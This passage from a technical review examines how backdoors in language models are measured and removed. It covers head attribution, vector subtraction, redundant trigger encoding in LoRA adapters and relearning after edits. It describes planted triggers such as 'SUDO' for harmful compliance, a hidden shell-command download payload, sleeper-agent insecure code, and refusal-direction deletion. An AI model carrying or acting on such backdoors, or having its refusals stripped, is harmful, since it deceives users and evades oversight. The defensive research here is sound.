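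### Recovered accuracy

Recovered accuracy is the share of triggered inputs that the edited model labels correctly. If *f′* is the edited model and *y*ᵢ is the true label of input *x*ᵢ, then

$$\mathrm{RA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[f'(\tau(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct label and 0 otherwise. The same measure appears as "poisoned accuracy" in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025).

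ASR and recovered accuracy don't have to add up to 100%. For the orthogonalized Tiny ImageNet models in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, ASR was 1.3% and recovered accuracy was 56.4%, so about 42% of triggered images got a wrong label other than the attacker's target. The edited models also mislabeled 29.6% of clean images, so ordinary errors could account for most of that 42%. The researchers attribute at least part of the gap between recovered and clean accuracy to the trigger distorting the image.

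Clean accuracy can therefore be too strict a standard. A fairer one is the accuracy of a model without the backdoor on the same triggered inputs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) used this standard to compare defenses that retrain text classifiers. In one test, the trigger was an unusual sentence structure, and the attacker wanted Llama-2 to label negative film reviews as positive. A model trained only on clean data labeled 79.0% of the restructured reviews correctly.

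| Defense | Negative reviews labeled positive | Accuracy on all triggered reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization | 6.0% | 66.9% |
| Trigger-invariant unlearning | 20.0% | 79.4% |

The first defense trains the model to avoid its triggered outputs, and the second trains it to give the same output with and without the trigger. The first does better at preventing the output the attacker wanted, but the trigger now seems to push reviews toward "negative" instead. If half the reviews are negative and the model gets 94% of those right, an overall accuracy of 66.9% means it gets only about 40% of the positive reviews right. The size of this effect is uncertain because the first defense's accuracy varied widely over three training runs.

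Free-form text has no single correct label, so for SafeSeek, Yu and colleagues used ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. The table shows three working versions of the method on Llama's refusal backdoor. Before the edit, the ROUGE score on triggered prompts was 2.9%.

| Units that the mask can remove | ASR | ROUGE on triggered prompts | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
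| Individual outputs of weight matrices | 0.0% | 52.7% | 72.0% |
| Whole attention heads | 6.6% | 63.4% | 72.9% |
| Attention heads and MLP outputs | 0.8% | 74.6% | 65.1% |

The version with the lowest ASR also has the lowest ROUGE score, so choosing by ASR alone would reject versions whose answers are much closer to the references. But ROUGE measures word overlap, which is a crude measure of quality because a good answer can use different words. Even the original model, before the backdoor was added, scored only 50.1% on the triggered prompts.

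### Ranking attention heads in *Backdoor Attribution*

The choice of measure mattered more in an earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Backdoor Attribution* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which looked for the attention heads that carry a backdoor. An attention block contains several heads that work in parallel, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream.

They planted three backdoors in each of two models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The first made the model label sports news as world news. The second made it respond with the same word-for-word refusal to every request that began with "Current year: 2024". The third made it comply with harmful requests containing the word "SUDO".

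To rank the heads, the researchers first recorded the output $a_{ij}$ of head *j* in layer *i* at the last prompt token and averaged it over triggered prompts. They then ran each clean prompt *x*, replaced that one head's output with the triggered average $\bar a_{ij}$, and measured how much more likely the payload *y′* became:

$$\mathrm{CIE}_{ij}(x) = P\left(y' \mid x,\ a_{ij} \leftarrow \bar a_{ij}\right)^{1/|y'|} - P\left(y' \mid x\right)^{1/|y'|}.$$

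CIE stands for causal indirect effect, and |*y′*| is the number of tokens in the payload. The exponent converts the probability of the whole payload into a per-token average, so that long payloads don't automatically score low. If the probability of a two-token payload rises from 0.01 to 0.09, the score is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2. Heads are ranked by their average score over clean prompts. Since the payload is already known, the model can compute the probabilities of all its tokens in one pass.

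A high score means that the head can promote the payload on a clean prompt, but the head may not be necessary for producing the payload on a triggered prompt. Scoring heads separately can also miss those that matter only in combination. The researchers therefore tested the ranking by zeroing the outputs of the top heads on triggered prompts.

| Model | Backdoor | ASR, no heads removed | 8 heads | 16 heads | 32 heads |
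|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | wrong label | 100.0% | 95.2% | 29.0% | 9.7% |
| Llama-2 | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 99.2% | 98.4% | 69.5% |
| Llama-2 | harmful answers | 75.8% | 11.7% | 7.8% | 3.5% |
| Qwen2.5 | wrong label | 91.9% | 85.5% | 59.7% | 30.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 87.5% | 82.4% | 90.6% |
| Qwen2.5 | harmful answers | 78.9% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 54.3% |

Yu and colleagues conclude that removing 32 heads, about 3% of the total, is enough to reduce the ASR by over 90%. That holds in only two of the six cases, both in Llama-2. In Qwen2.5, removing 32 heads weakened the fixed refusal less than removing 16 did. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers*, the version by Yu, Zhou and colleagues listed for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, repeats the 90% claim in its abstract.

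The three backdoors also have different counting rules. For the fixed refusal, only a response with the exact phrase counts as a successful attack. For the wrong label, only the answer "World" counts, so a sports story labeled "Business" counts as blocked. For harmful answers, any response that contains no phrase from a list of refusals counts as a successful attack. Nonsense responses would therefore raise the ASR for this backdoor but lower it for the other two.

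### Subtracting the backdoor vector

The second edit in *Backdoor Attribution* combines the top 32 heads into a single "backdoor vector", the sum of their average outputs on triggered prompts:

$$V = \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{top }32} \bar a_{ij}.$$

The researchers subtracted *V* from the residual stream at the last token position of triggered prompts, one layer at a time. They also added it to clean prompts. The table gives the result at the most effective layer in each case. The random vectors are sums over 32 randomly chosen heads.

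| Model | Backdoor | ASR with trigger | After subtracting *V* | After subtracting a random vector | Clean prompts after adding *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | wrong label | 100.0% | 1.6% | 92.3% | 48.4% |
| Llama-2 | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 4.7% | 89.8% | 66.0% |
| Llama-2 | harmful answers | 75.8% | 0.4% | 71.4% | 85.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | wrong label | 91.9% | 0.0% | 89.7% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5 | fixed refusal | 100.0% | 25.0% | 93.4% | 48.1% |
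| Qwen2.5 | harmful answers | 78.9% | 55.9% | 73.1% | 26.6% |

Subtraction works much better than head removal in most of these cases, and the random vectors have little effect. General damage doesn't easily explain the increase on clean prompts, at least for the fixed refusal, because a damaged model is unlikely to produce one exact sentence by accident.

However, *V* is computed from triggered activations alone, without subtracting clean ones. Yu and colleagues reason that averaging over many prompts leaves only what is due to the backdoor. Averaging cancels what varies from prompt to prompt, but it keeps whatever these heads add to every prompt, with or without the trigger. Subtracting *V* removes that ordinary signal too, which could harm the answer. Computing *V* from the difference between each head's triggered and clean averages would avoid this.

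The random comparison has a weakness too. The top heads may have larger outputs than most, and the researchers do not report scaling the random vectors to the length of *V*. They also do not report how either edit affects the quality of the model's answers.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

In 2026, an independent researcher used Yu and colleagues' code to rebuild the fixed-refusal backdoor in both models and repeat both edits. The test used 256 prompts not used in the backdoor training. Under the original exact-phrase rule, the results were broadly similar to Yu and colleagues'. With 32 heads removed, the ASR was 65.2% for Llama-2 and 74.2% for Qwen2.5.

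The researcher then had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, sort every response into one of four categories:

- **Good** responses answered the request appropriately and accurately.
- **Strange** responses contained an appropriate answer along with irrelevant material or small errors.
- **Wrong** responses contained a falsehood, missed the question or ignored part of the instruction.
- **Refused** responses declined the request or made up an excuse.

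Many apparent successes were refusals worded differently. When the researcher removed 32 heads from Llama-2, 58 of the 256 responses contained some variation of "We are sorry". Subtracting the backdoor vector at layer 20, the best layer by ASR, made Llama-2 respond with "Sorry. I can not help with that." 69.5% of the time.

To put a number on how far the model had returned to normal, the researcher defined a behavioral attack success rate:

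$$\mathrm{BASR} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the trigger}}.$$

A BASR of 0 means that the edited model gives as many good answers to triggered prompts as the backdoored model gives to ordinary ones, and a BASR of 1 means that the edited model gives none. If an edit restored half of the expected good answers and turned the rest into newly worded refusals, the ASR would be 0 but the BASR would be 0.5.

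For Llama-2, 30.47% of the answers were good after subtraction, compared with an expected 65.63%. These percentages correspond to 78 and 168 of 256 prompts, so

$$\mathrm{BASR} = 1 - \frac{30.47}{65.63} = 1 - \frac{78}{168} \approx 0.536.$$

Subtraction reduced the score by about 46 percentage points from 100%. For Qwen2.5, 20.70% of answers were good, against an expected 73.83%, and the score fell from 99.5% to 72.0%.

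| Edit | Model | Apparent success by exact phrase | Success by the new evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the backdoor vector | Llama-2 | 95% | 46% |
| Subtracting the backdoor vector | Qwen2.5 | 75% | 28% |
| Removing 32 heads | Llama-2 | about 30% | 1% |

The first two rows compare the best layer under each measure. For Llama-2, choosing by ASR gives layer 20 and a reported success rate of 95%. But only about 3% of the answers at that layer were good, about 5% of the expected number, so the edit restored almost none of the model's normal behavior. Layer 11 had the most good answers, about ten times as many as layer 20, and less than half as many refusals.

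The behavioral score combines the effects of a surviving backdoor with damage caused by the edit. A refusal and a garbled answer both lower the share of good answers, but only the refusal is what this attacker wants. Llama-2's score of 53.6% therefore doesn't mean that the trigger still controls 53.6% of responses. We need the four categories to tell how much of the failure comes from each cause.

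Removing heads also affected answers to clean prompts, so those heads do more than carry the trigger. In Qwen2.5, removing two heads began to worsen answers to ordinary requests, while the attack success rate (ASR) hardly changed until four were removed. In Llama-2, the ASR changed noticeably only when 32 heads were removed, which also made clean answers worse. Both models began to refuse some harmless requests. As with projection, replacing a head's output with its average on clean prompts, instead of with zero, would be a fairer test of whether the trigger depends on that head.

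#### How reliable the new figures are

To check the judge, the researcher labeled 280 responses by hand and agreed with Gemini on 256 of them (91.4%). After reading Gemini's reasoning for the other 24, the researcher attributed 13 disagreements to Gemini's errors and 11 to human error. If every label they agreed on was right, Gemini's accuracy was 95.4% and the researcher's was 96.1%. These estimates are generous, because the researcher had made the original labels and could see the judge's arguments when settling the disagreements. Still, an error rate of several percent could not produce a gap as large as the one between 95% and 46%.

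Sampling error is larger. If we treat the triggered and ordinary answers as independent, the 95% interval for the share of expected good answers that Llama-2 recovered is roughly 38% to 57%. The same prompts were also used to choose the best layer, which biases the estimate upward.

The results come from one researcher, two small models and one fixed-output backdoor. The payload was a refusal, which chat models already produce in many forms, so the exact-phrase rule was especially likely to miss variants. A backdoor that changes a classification label would produce fewer variants. The fine-tuning also lowered the quality of Qwen2.5's ordinary answers, and a cleaner training set might give different results. The re-evaluation is strong evidence against trusting an exact-phrase ASR for this kind of backdoor, but its percentages may not hold for other backdoors or for projection along a mean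 difference.

### A short test protocol

A better test runs the same set of prompts in several versions, through both the unedited and the edited model.

| Version of each prompt | What to count | Expected result if the block is specific |
|---|---|---|
| With the trigger | the payload, its variants and good answers | almost no payload in any wording, and as many good answers as the unedited model gives without the trigger |
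| Without the trigger | good answers and accidental payloads | same as the unedited model |
| With a fake trigger | good answers and accidental payloads | same as the unedited model |
| Direct request for the payload | whether the model complies | same as the unedited model |

The fake trigger shows whether the edit interferes with unusual phrases in general. It also gives a fairer baseline when the inserted phrase makes the prompt harder to answer. A classifier test should leave out inputs that already belong to the target class, as *BadEngram* (2026) does in its study of backdoors in a language model's lookup memory. Its triggered inputs and their clean versions all come from other classes, so a prediction of the target class counts as a successful attack if the input is triggered and a false activation if it is clean. A pass on all four versions applies only to the model as edited, and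 a little further training might still bring the payload back.

**Random directions of equal size.** Projecting out a random direction is a weak control because a typical activation has only a small component along it. The control should move each activation as far as the real edit does. If the real edit changes the coefficient along the trigger direction *r* from *a* to *a′*, the control applies the same change along a random unit vector *u*:

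$$h' = h + (a' - a)\,u.$$

A trigger direction that is no better than random would still rank first against 19 random directions 5% of the time. Each random direction should get the same search over layers and strengths as the trigger direction.

The final test should use prompts that appeared in neither the search for settings nor the backdoor training. In the re-evaluation, Qwen2.5 with 32 heads removed had an attack success rate of 80.9% on prompts from the backdoor training and 74.2% on new ones.

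A reported rate of zero can still leave considerable uncertainty about the true rate. Apart from the averages for random vectors, the wrong-label rates in *Backdoor Attribution* are all multiples of 1/62, which suggests that only 62 test prompts counted toward them. If none of 62 independent trials produces a payload, the true rate could still be almost 5% at the 95% confidence level. With 256 trials, the limit is about 1.2%. For ratios such as the BASR, the experimenter can estimate a confidence interval by resampling whole prompts, keeping each prompt's triggered and clean answers together, and recalculating the ratio each time.

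The model should write complete answers, because a payload can begin after a normal opening. The experimenter should save every answer and have a person read a sample from each condition without knowing which edit produced which answer. If the edit uses an SAE, the experimenter should also generate answers with the reconstruction alone for comparison.

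## When the trigger is encoded in more than one place

Ablating one direction can fail to block a backdoor if the model encodes the trigger in more than one place. Suppose two perpendicular directions in the residual stream add 4 and 3 to a payload score, and the model produces the payload whenever the score is above 2. Deleting the stronger direction leaves a score of 3 and deleting the weaker one leaves 4, so the model produces the payload unless both are deleted. An experimenter who tests one direction at a time would wrongly conclude that the backdoor depends on neither.

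In this example, deleting any one direction leaves the attack success rate at 100% but cuts the score by about half. It therefore helps to measure a continuous score too, such as the logit of the payload's first token minus the logit of the token the model would otherwise choose. If deleting a direction lowers this score without changing the answer, the next step is to delete it together with others.

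### Four forms of redundancy

The extra copies can be in different kinds of places, and each leaves its own pattern of remaining payloads.

| Location of the copies | What a narrow edit leaves behind | Ablation that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Several directions at one layer and position | the payload on every prompt, or only on certain kinds of prompts | delete the whole subspace at that site |
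| Different directions in different modules | the payload, even after deleting one shared direction from every module | delete each module's own direction, all at once |
| Several token positions | the payload, sometimes starting partway through the answer | apply the same edit at every position, including generated tokens |
| The model's own generated text | the payload, mainly after the text has restated the trigger | keep the edit on and replace the text with text that omits the trigger |

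The backdoored behavior can return late in an answer because other token positions hold copies of the trigger representation or because the model has restated the trigger in its own text, and these two causes are easy to confuse. When the model restates the trigger, the new tokens pass through the embedding and every layer again. The model may represent "2024" in its own reasoning along a different direction from "2024" in the user's prompt, so ablating the prompt's direction at every position can still miss the restated trigger.

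A signal can also be in several places without being redundant. If layer 5 passes it to layer 12, which passes it to layer 20, all three layers hold it, but ablating it in any one of them stops the payload, because there is no parallel route. The payload may also survive because later layers start compensating only after the ablation, in which case no second copy was active before it.

### How much one deletion removes of another direction

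Two directions are rarely perpendicular, so deleting one usually removes part of the other. If *r*₁ and *r*₂ are unit vectors at an angle θ, deleting *r*₁ turns *r*₂ into *r*₂ − (cos θ)*r*₁, which removes a fraction cos²θ of its squared length. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is usually nearly perpendicular to *r*₂, so deleting it removes almost none of *r*₂.

Suppose the trigger shifts the activation by 4*r*₁ + 3*r*₂ and each unit along either direction adds 1 to the payload score. Deleting *r*₁ then leaves a score of 3(1 − cos θ), and deleting *r*₂ leaves 4(1 − cos θ).

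| Angle | Squared length of one direction removed with the other | Score after deleting *r*₁ | Score after deleting *r*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0% | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| 75° | 7% | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 65° | 18% | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 45° | 50% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

With the threshold at 2, deleting either direction alone fails at 75°. At 65°, deleting the stronger direction is enough, and at 45°, deleting either one works. Beyond 90°, the overlap makes a single deletion less effective. At 105°, deleting *r*₁ leaves 3.8 because it also removes the part of *r*₂ that pointed against *r*₁.

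The same overlap causes side effects. Kim and colleagues found that deleting the backdoor direction from one Gemma model raised the share of harmful requests it answered by 14.0 percentage points. The increase fell to 11.6 points when they protected the main refusal direction, and to 5.8 points when they protected four refusal directions and corrected for drift between layers. Most of the overlap between backdoor and refusal lay outside the main refusal direction, so measuring the backdoor direction's angle to that direction alone would have missed it.

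Orthogonal directions can still affect each other because later layers are nonlinear. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026), a study of refusal removal, cites earlier work in which intervening on one refusal direction affected others orthogonal to it.

These sums also assume that the experimenter found the two directions separately. A difference of means would give the single vector 4*r*₁ + 3*r*₂, and deleting it would remove both contributions. The usual method therefore works when the two directions always appear in the same proportion, but has difficulty when that proportion varies between prompts.

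Suppose the trigger is encoded in two perpendicular directions, shifting the activations by (8, 0) on half of the prompts and by (0, 6) on the other half. The mean shift is (4, 3), and removing the component along it leaves (2.88, −3.84) on the first half and (−2.88, 3.84) on the second. If the model adds the two coordinates, the scores are −0.96 and 0.96, and the payload stops. But if one coordinate above 2 is enough to activate the payload, it survives on every prompt, even though the average shift at that site is now zero.

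### Different directions in different modules

The most detailed test of redundancy across modules comes from Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*. They studied backdoors in LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people download and add to an existing model. For a weight matrix *W*, the adapter adds

$$\Delta W = \beta BA,$$

where *A* compresses the module's input to eight numbers, *B* turns those numbers into an output, and β is a fixed scale. Each adapted weight matrix counts as one module. The main model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, has 168 of them, seven in each of 24 layers.

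The training data contained 1,000 ordinary technical instructions and 50 poisoned ones. The trigger was a code comment at the end of the prompt, and the payload was a shell command that downloads and runs a script. The main test combined 12 prompts with 20 suffixes, most of which were not the exact trigger. The backdoored model produced the payload on 60.4% of these inputs, and on all 12 prompts with the exact trigger.

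For each module, Fu and Gao recorded how the adapter's output changed when they added each of six suffixes to each of 12 prompts. They subtracted the average of the 72 changes, took the top singular vector of what remained, and projected it out of *B*. This is nearly the opposite of using a difference of means, because it discards the average change and selects the direction along which the changes vary most.

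| Edit | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Random directions | 72.9% |
| One direction shared by all modules with the same output size | 24.2% |
| Shared direction, with the size of the edit matched | 9.6% |
| Each module's own direction | 0.0% |

The module-specific edit also reduced the rate from 70.3% to 0% on 1,000 inputs built from 50 new instructions.

#### The residual-energy bound

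Fu and Gao explain the failure of the shared direction with a bound. If the columns of Δ_m are module *m*'s 72 differences, *u*_m is their main direction and *u*_g is the shared one, then

$$\frac{\lVert (I - u_g u_g^\top)\,\Delta_m \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_m \rVert^2} \;\ge\; 1 - \cos^2(u_g, u_m).$$

This applies the angle rule above to energy, the summed squared length of all the differences. The average cosine between shared and module-specific directions ranged from 0.079 to 0.139, depending on output size. For the largest average, 1 − 0.139² = 0.981, so deleting the shared directions should leave at least 98.1% of the energy.

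That figure is correct only if all of a module's differences lie along *u*_m. If 60% of the energy lies along *u*_m and 40% along a perpendicular direction, deleting a shared direction equal to the perpendicular one removes 40% of the energy, even though its cosine with *u*_m is zero. In this adapter, deleting the main direction left 58.3% of the differences' overall length, or about a third of their energy, in other directions. The shared deletion may therefore have removed much more than 2%, which would help explain how it cut the success rate by more than half.

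The comparison is also biased against shared directions, because modules with the same output size don't necessarily write into the same space. In this model, the group with 896-dimensional outputs includes the attention queries, which are only used to compute attention weights, as well as the attention and MLP outputs, which are added to the residual stream. There is no reason to expect a direction in query space to match one in the residual stream.

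Results from the residual stream are much better. Kim and colleagues used one direction per layer, over layers 12 to 34 of their Gemma model, and reduced the average success rate of six backdoors from 99.5% to 1.7%. On a Qwen model, the average fell from 99.1% to 5.0%. They installed these backdoors with LoRA too. Their "single direction" is estimated separately at each layer, but all modules in a layer that write to the residual stream share the same estimate.

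Fu and Gao's version of that method did worse, leaving a success rate of 27.5%, but it is a different edit, so the result is only weak evidence about the original method. Kim and colleagues remove all of the weights' output along the backdoor direction *b* by adjusting only the part of *b* outside the protected directions. Fu and Gao instead project out that outside part, which leaves a share of *b* equal to its squared cosine with the protected direction. This share averaged 0.547 in their adapter, so more than half of *b* remained.

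#### Parallel copies or a chain

Module-specific deletion succeeds, but that doesn't show that each of the 168 modules holds a sufficient copy of the trigger. Fu and Gao also edited groups of modules, again using each module's own direction.

| Modules edited | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4% |
| Layers 0–7 | 68.8% |
| Layers 8–15 | 54.2% |
| Layers 16–23 | 0.0% |
| All attention modules | 46.2% |
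| All MLP modules | 0.0% |

Editing the last eight layers was enough to block the backdoor. If the early layers had their own complete route to the payload, that route should have survived the edit. This fits a chain of modules that ends in the late layers, with each module using different coordinates. Editing the early layers could fail because the late layers still receive enough of the trigger signal or can pick it up directly from the input.

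The module-specific edit was also less precise than one might infer from the 0%. Fu and Gao measured perplexity on ordinary reference answers, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. Perplexity was 23.3 after the edit, 24.6 with the adapter removed, and 6.1 for an adapter trained only on the 1,000 clean examples. By that measure, the edited adapter was only slightly better than no adapter. The edit preserved more of what another adapter had learned, which was to use a fixed answer format. After the edit, 86% of answers kept the format, down from 100%.

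### Calibration without the trigger

Fu and Gao also blocked backdoors without knowing the trigger. They estimated the directions from polite suffixes such as "thank you", then tested an adapter with three triggers and three payloads. The success rate on the real triggers fell from 94.4% to 0%.

This works because *B* amplifies some inputs more than others. Let σ₁ and σ₂ be its two largest singular values, and let *u*₁ be the output direction that goes with σ₁. A suffix changes the eight numbers entering *B* by a vector with component *c*₁ along the most amplified input direction and length *c*⊥ perpendicular to it. The angle φ between the resulting output change and *u*₁ then satisfies

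$$\tan\varphi \;\le\; \frac{\sigma_2}{\sigma_1}\cdot\frac{c_\perp}{|c_1|}.$$

The median ratio σ₂/σ₁ in the main adapter was 0.67, so an input change at 45° to the most amplified direction would produce an output change no more than 34° from *u*₁. The inequality holds for every matrix, so Fu and Gao's check of 11,880 cases, which found no exceptions, confirms only their arithmetic. More usefully, they found that the directions they estimated from polite suffixes had a median cosine of 0.92 with *u*₁, compared with 0.88 for those from suffixes that included the real trigger.

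Both sets of suffixes thus mostly recover the adapter's strongest output direction. Deleting that direction blocks a backdoor that relies on it, but the method does not distinguish a backdoor from anything else an adapter has learned. When Fu and Gao applied the method to a clean adapter trained to give short answers, the average answer grew from 56 to 119 characters, most of the way back to the base model's 141.

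A trigger based on sentence structure was harder to block. After the polite-suffix edit, the payload still appeared on 54.2% of inputs written with a double negative. Fu and Gao attribute this to a signal spread over several directions, and deleting six directions per module reduced the rate to 0%. But these adapters have only eight directions, so deleting six comes close to deleting the adapter. The polite suffixes may also have given a poor estimate of the direction for the sentence-structure trigger. Estimating one direction from the real trigger and deleting only that would distinguish between the two explanations.

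Several triggers can share one direction. Fu and Gao trained one adapter to respond to a code comment with a shell command and to "hello" with a phishing message in Chinese. About 81% of the energy lay along one direction, and deleting that direction blocked both payloads.

#### The Spark-X2.6-4B exception

Deleting one direction per module worked on four sizes of Qwen2.5 and on InternLM2.5-1.8B, but it failed on Spark-X2.6-4B. There, the backdoor's success rate over all suffixes fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%, and the exact trigger still worked every time.

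Fu and Gao ruled out some simple causes. Setting *B* to zero stopped the payload, so the backdoor was in the adapter. The differences were nearly as consistent across prompts as in the smallest Qwen model. When they scaled the whole adapter down to 70% of its original strength, the exact trigger worked 91.7% of the time. It worked 25.0% of the time at 50% strength and never at 30%. They conclude that the backdoor was spread redundantly over all eight directions.

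The scaling test alone doesn't show that the trigger is spread across several directions. In the opening example, any scale below 2/7, or about 29%, blocks the payload whether the score of 7 comes from one direction or from eight, because the test measures only the total signal relative to the threshold. The failed deletion makes spreading more plausible, though a consistent but wrong direction would produce the same two results. A more direct test would delete two, three and then more directions from each module and compare the results with deleting equal numbers of random directions from the same adapter.

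### When brief retraining restores the payload

A deletion can push the payload score just below its threshold without removing everything that supports the payload. If the score falls from 7 to 1.9, the payload disappears, but a small change to the weights could bring it back. Fu and Gao looked for such remnants by briefly training edited models on a few poisoned examples and testing them after each pass.

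A model that never had the backdoor can also learn it from these examples, so how quickly the backdoor returns is informative only when compared with how quickly such a model learns it. The table includes repeated deletion, where each round removes one more direction from both the input and output sides of the adapter.

| Starting model | Length of trigger difference left | ASR after one pass | ASR after two passes |
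|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, never backdoored | – | 0% | 100% |
| One direction per module deleted from *B* | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Three rounds of deletion | 28% | 75% | 100% |
| Five rounds | 17% | 8% | 100% |
| Six rounds | 12% | 0% | 100% |
| Adapter trained on 1,000 clean examples | – | 0% | 42% |

In the first pass, the model with one deletion per module had a training loss of 0.40, compared with 2.27 for the base model. These results use only 12 prompts, but the contrast was the same with 50 prompts and three random seeds on a related adapter. Randomly rotating the original backdoored adapter, which preserves its size but scrambles its directions, eliminated the advantage, so the advantage depends on the particular directions that remain.

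After two passes of retraining, the never-backdoored model also produces the payload every time, so the comparison no longer shows anything about the deletion. The rapid return after one pass shows only that the remaining weights make the behavior easier to relearn. They might preserve a weakened response to the trigger, or they might make the payload easier to produce. The test doesn't show that the edited model still entered the conditional-intent state before retraining.

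Six rounds of deletion removed the model's head start in relearning the backdoor, but also about two-thirds of *B*'s overall size. At best, deletion alone makes the backdoor as hard to teach as it is in a model that never had it. Only training on clean examples, or adding weights from a clean adapter, made it harder.

### Copies at other positions and in generated text

Attention can combine information from several tokens, so an edit at one of them may remove only part of the signal. If a later position attends equally to three trigger tokens that each carry a signal of 9, it receives an average of 9. Deleting the signal at one token leaves 6, and deleting it at two leaves 3, so a backdoor with a threshold of 2 would still activate. Position also mattered in the vision-transformer experiments, where subtraction at every token restored far more labels than subtraction at the summary token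 alone.

Generated text can also carry the trigger signal, especially in models that reason in a scratchpad before answering. Suppose an edit weakens the "2024" signal from the prompt, but the model still writes "the current year is 2024" in its scratchpad. Every later token can then attend to that sentence as well as to the prompt.

A small experiment from 2025 may be an example of a trigger encoded in more than one place. An independent researcher trained Llama-3.1-8B to reason in a scratchpad and to write insecure code when the trigger was present, then tried to steer it toward secure code with three vectors. The vectors came from contrasting pairs of texts about code, sentiment and the trigger word.

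The researcher applied each vector at three strengths to 200 coding prompts with the trigger and 200 without it. The strongest setting made the model much less coherent, while the weakest had almost no effect. None of the vectors significantly reduced insecure code on triggered prompts, and steering seemed to increase it slightly on untriggered ones.

Steering sometimes changed the goal the model wrote in its scratchpad. In two published examples, the model wrote that it should promote good security practices because the year was 2024. The trigger was therefore still available as text after steering changed the stated goal. These are only two selected examples, and the researcher did not test whether the restated year caused the insecure code.

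The vectors themselves could have caused the insecure code. Reversing the code and sentiment vectors made a Llama model without the backdoor write more insecure code, but only moderately, and the researcher did not test the trigger-word vector this way. The experiment covered few contrasting pairs. It also added fixed vectors instead of projecting out an estimated trigger direction, so it provides little evidence about whether directional ablation would have worked.

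Measurement error may also have hidden a real effect. The researcher used another language model, DeepSeek-V3, to judge the code, and even the best judge tried misclassified a fairly high proportion of known examples. If a judge mislabels 20% of both secure and insecure code, a true difference of 20 percentage points appears as 12. Sampling error adds more uncertainty. With 200 prompts in each group and rates near 50%, the 95% interval for the difference is about ±10 points.

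A less likely explanation is that the model recovered from steering partway through its answers. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* reports such recoveries in 3.8% of cases for Llama-3.3-70B and under 1% for the other models tested. The result also comes from one trained model, and *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* found that the durability of such backdoors depends on the base model and training recipe.

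A test of the text route would keep the triggered prompt and vary both the steering and the scratchpad.

| | Scratchpad that restates the year | Same scratchpad without the year |
|---|---|---|
| **No steering** | baseline rate of insecure code | effect of removing the text alone |
| **Steering** | effect of steering alone | effect of doing both |

If the prompt and the scratchpad are redundant sources, changing either one alone should have little effect, and changing both should have a much larger one. The scratchpads should otherwise be identical, because a line such as "I should write vulnerable code" could produce the payload without any mention of the year. Anthropic's yes-or-no probe could also measure whether the internal warning signal rises again when the model writes the year.

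### Alternative triggers

Redundancy also occurs on the input side, when different inputs activate the same internal direction. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* examines this in image classifiers. Its method, called a feature-guided attack, first estimates the backdoor direction *d* from clean and triggered images. It then takes a clean image *x* and changes its pixels in small steps to increase

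$$J(x) = -\mathrm{CE}(f(x), y_t) + \beta\,\langle \varphi(x), d\rangle.$$

The first term increases as the classifier *f* becomes more confident in the attacker's label *y*_t (CE is the cross-entropy loss). The second, weighted by β, increases as the image's internal features φ(*x*) move along the backdoor direction. A limit on how much any pixel can change keeps the image close to the original. The resulting alternative trigger is a different pattern for each image, but it should use the same internal mechanism as the original trigger.

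The researchers ran this search on classifiers that had already gone through a defense. BAN fine-tunes the network while disturbing its neurons, and NAD fine-tunes it to imitate a clean teacher network. The table gives success rates on CIFAR10, where chance is 10%.

| Original attack | Original trigger after BAN | Alternative trigger after BAN | Original trigger after NAD | Alternative trigger after NAD |
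|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (small patch) | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| WaNet (slight warping) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blend (faint picture) | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Input-Aware (varies by image) | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

Both defenses mostly stopped the original triggers, but the search still found inputs that produced the attacker's label. It also found such inputs after the researchers trained classifiers to give the correct labels to images with the original trigger. Training on the alternative triggers did not work well either. On CIFAR10, the patterns used in that training still worked 96% to 99% of the time for three of the four attacks on one network.

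Ordinary image classifiers are also vulnerable to small, carefully chosen pixel changes, so these results may not be evidence of a surviving backdoor. A standard targeted attack that ignored the backdoor direction succeeded 97% to 99% of the time against three of the four CIFAR10 backdoors, even with the smallest of three pixel limits. The study found that the original trigger patterns succeeded at rates near chance on clean classifiers, but it gives no success rate for the search itself on those classifiers. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the 63% to 88% is due to the backdoor.

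The feature-guided images align more closely with *d* than those from the standard attack, but the feature-guided search explicitly rewards that alignment. As in the vision transformers, *d* may also include ordinary evidence for the target class. A better test would be to delete *d* from the features of both a backdoored classifier and a clean one, then repeat the standard search on each. If the alternative triggers depend on *d*, deleting it should reduce their success to the clean classifier's level.

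Ablating a direction may block more triggers than training against one known pattern. If many triggers act through the same direction, deleting it could block all of them, including ones the defender has never seen.

### How many directions to remove

Research on refusal has done more to compare deleting one direction with deleting several than research on backdoors has. The refusal experiments aim to make a model answer harmful requests. *SOM Directions are Better than One* (2025) finds several related directions with a self-organizing map, which places a grid of reference points over the activations. Deleting these directions together made Qwen2-7B answer 96.0% of harmful requests, compared with 78.0% for a single direction.

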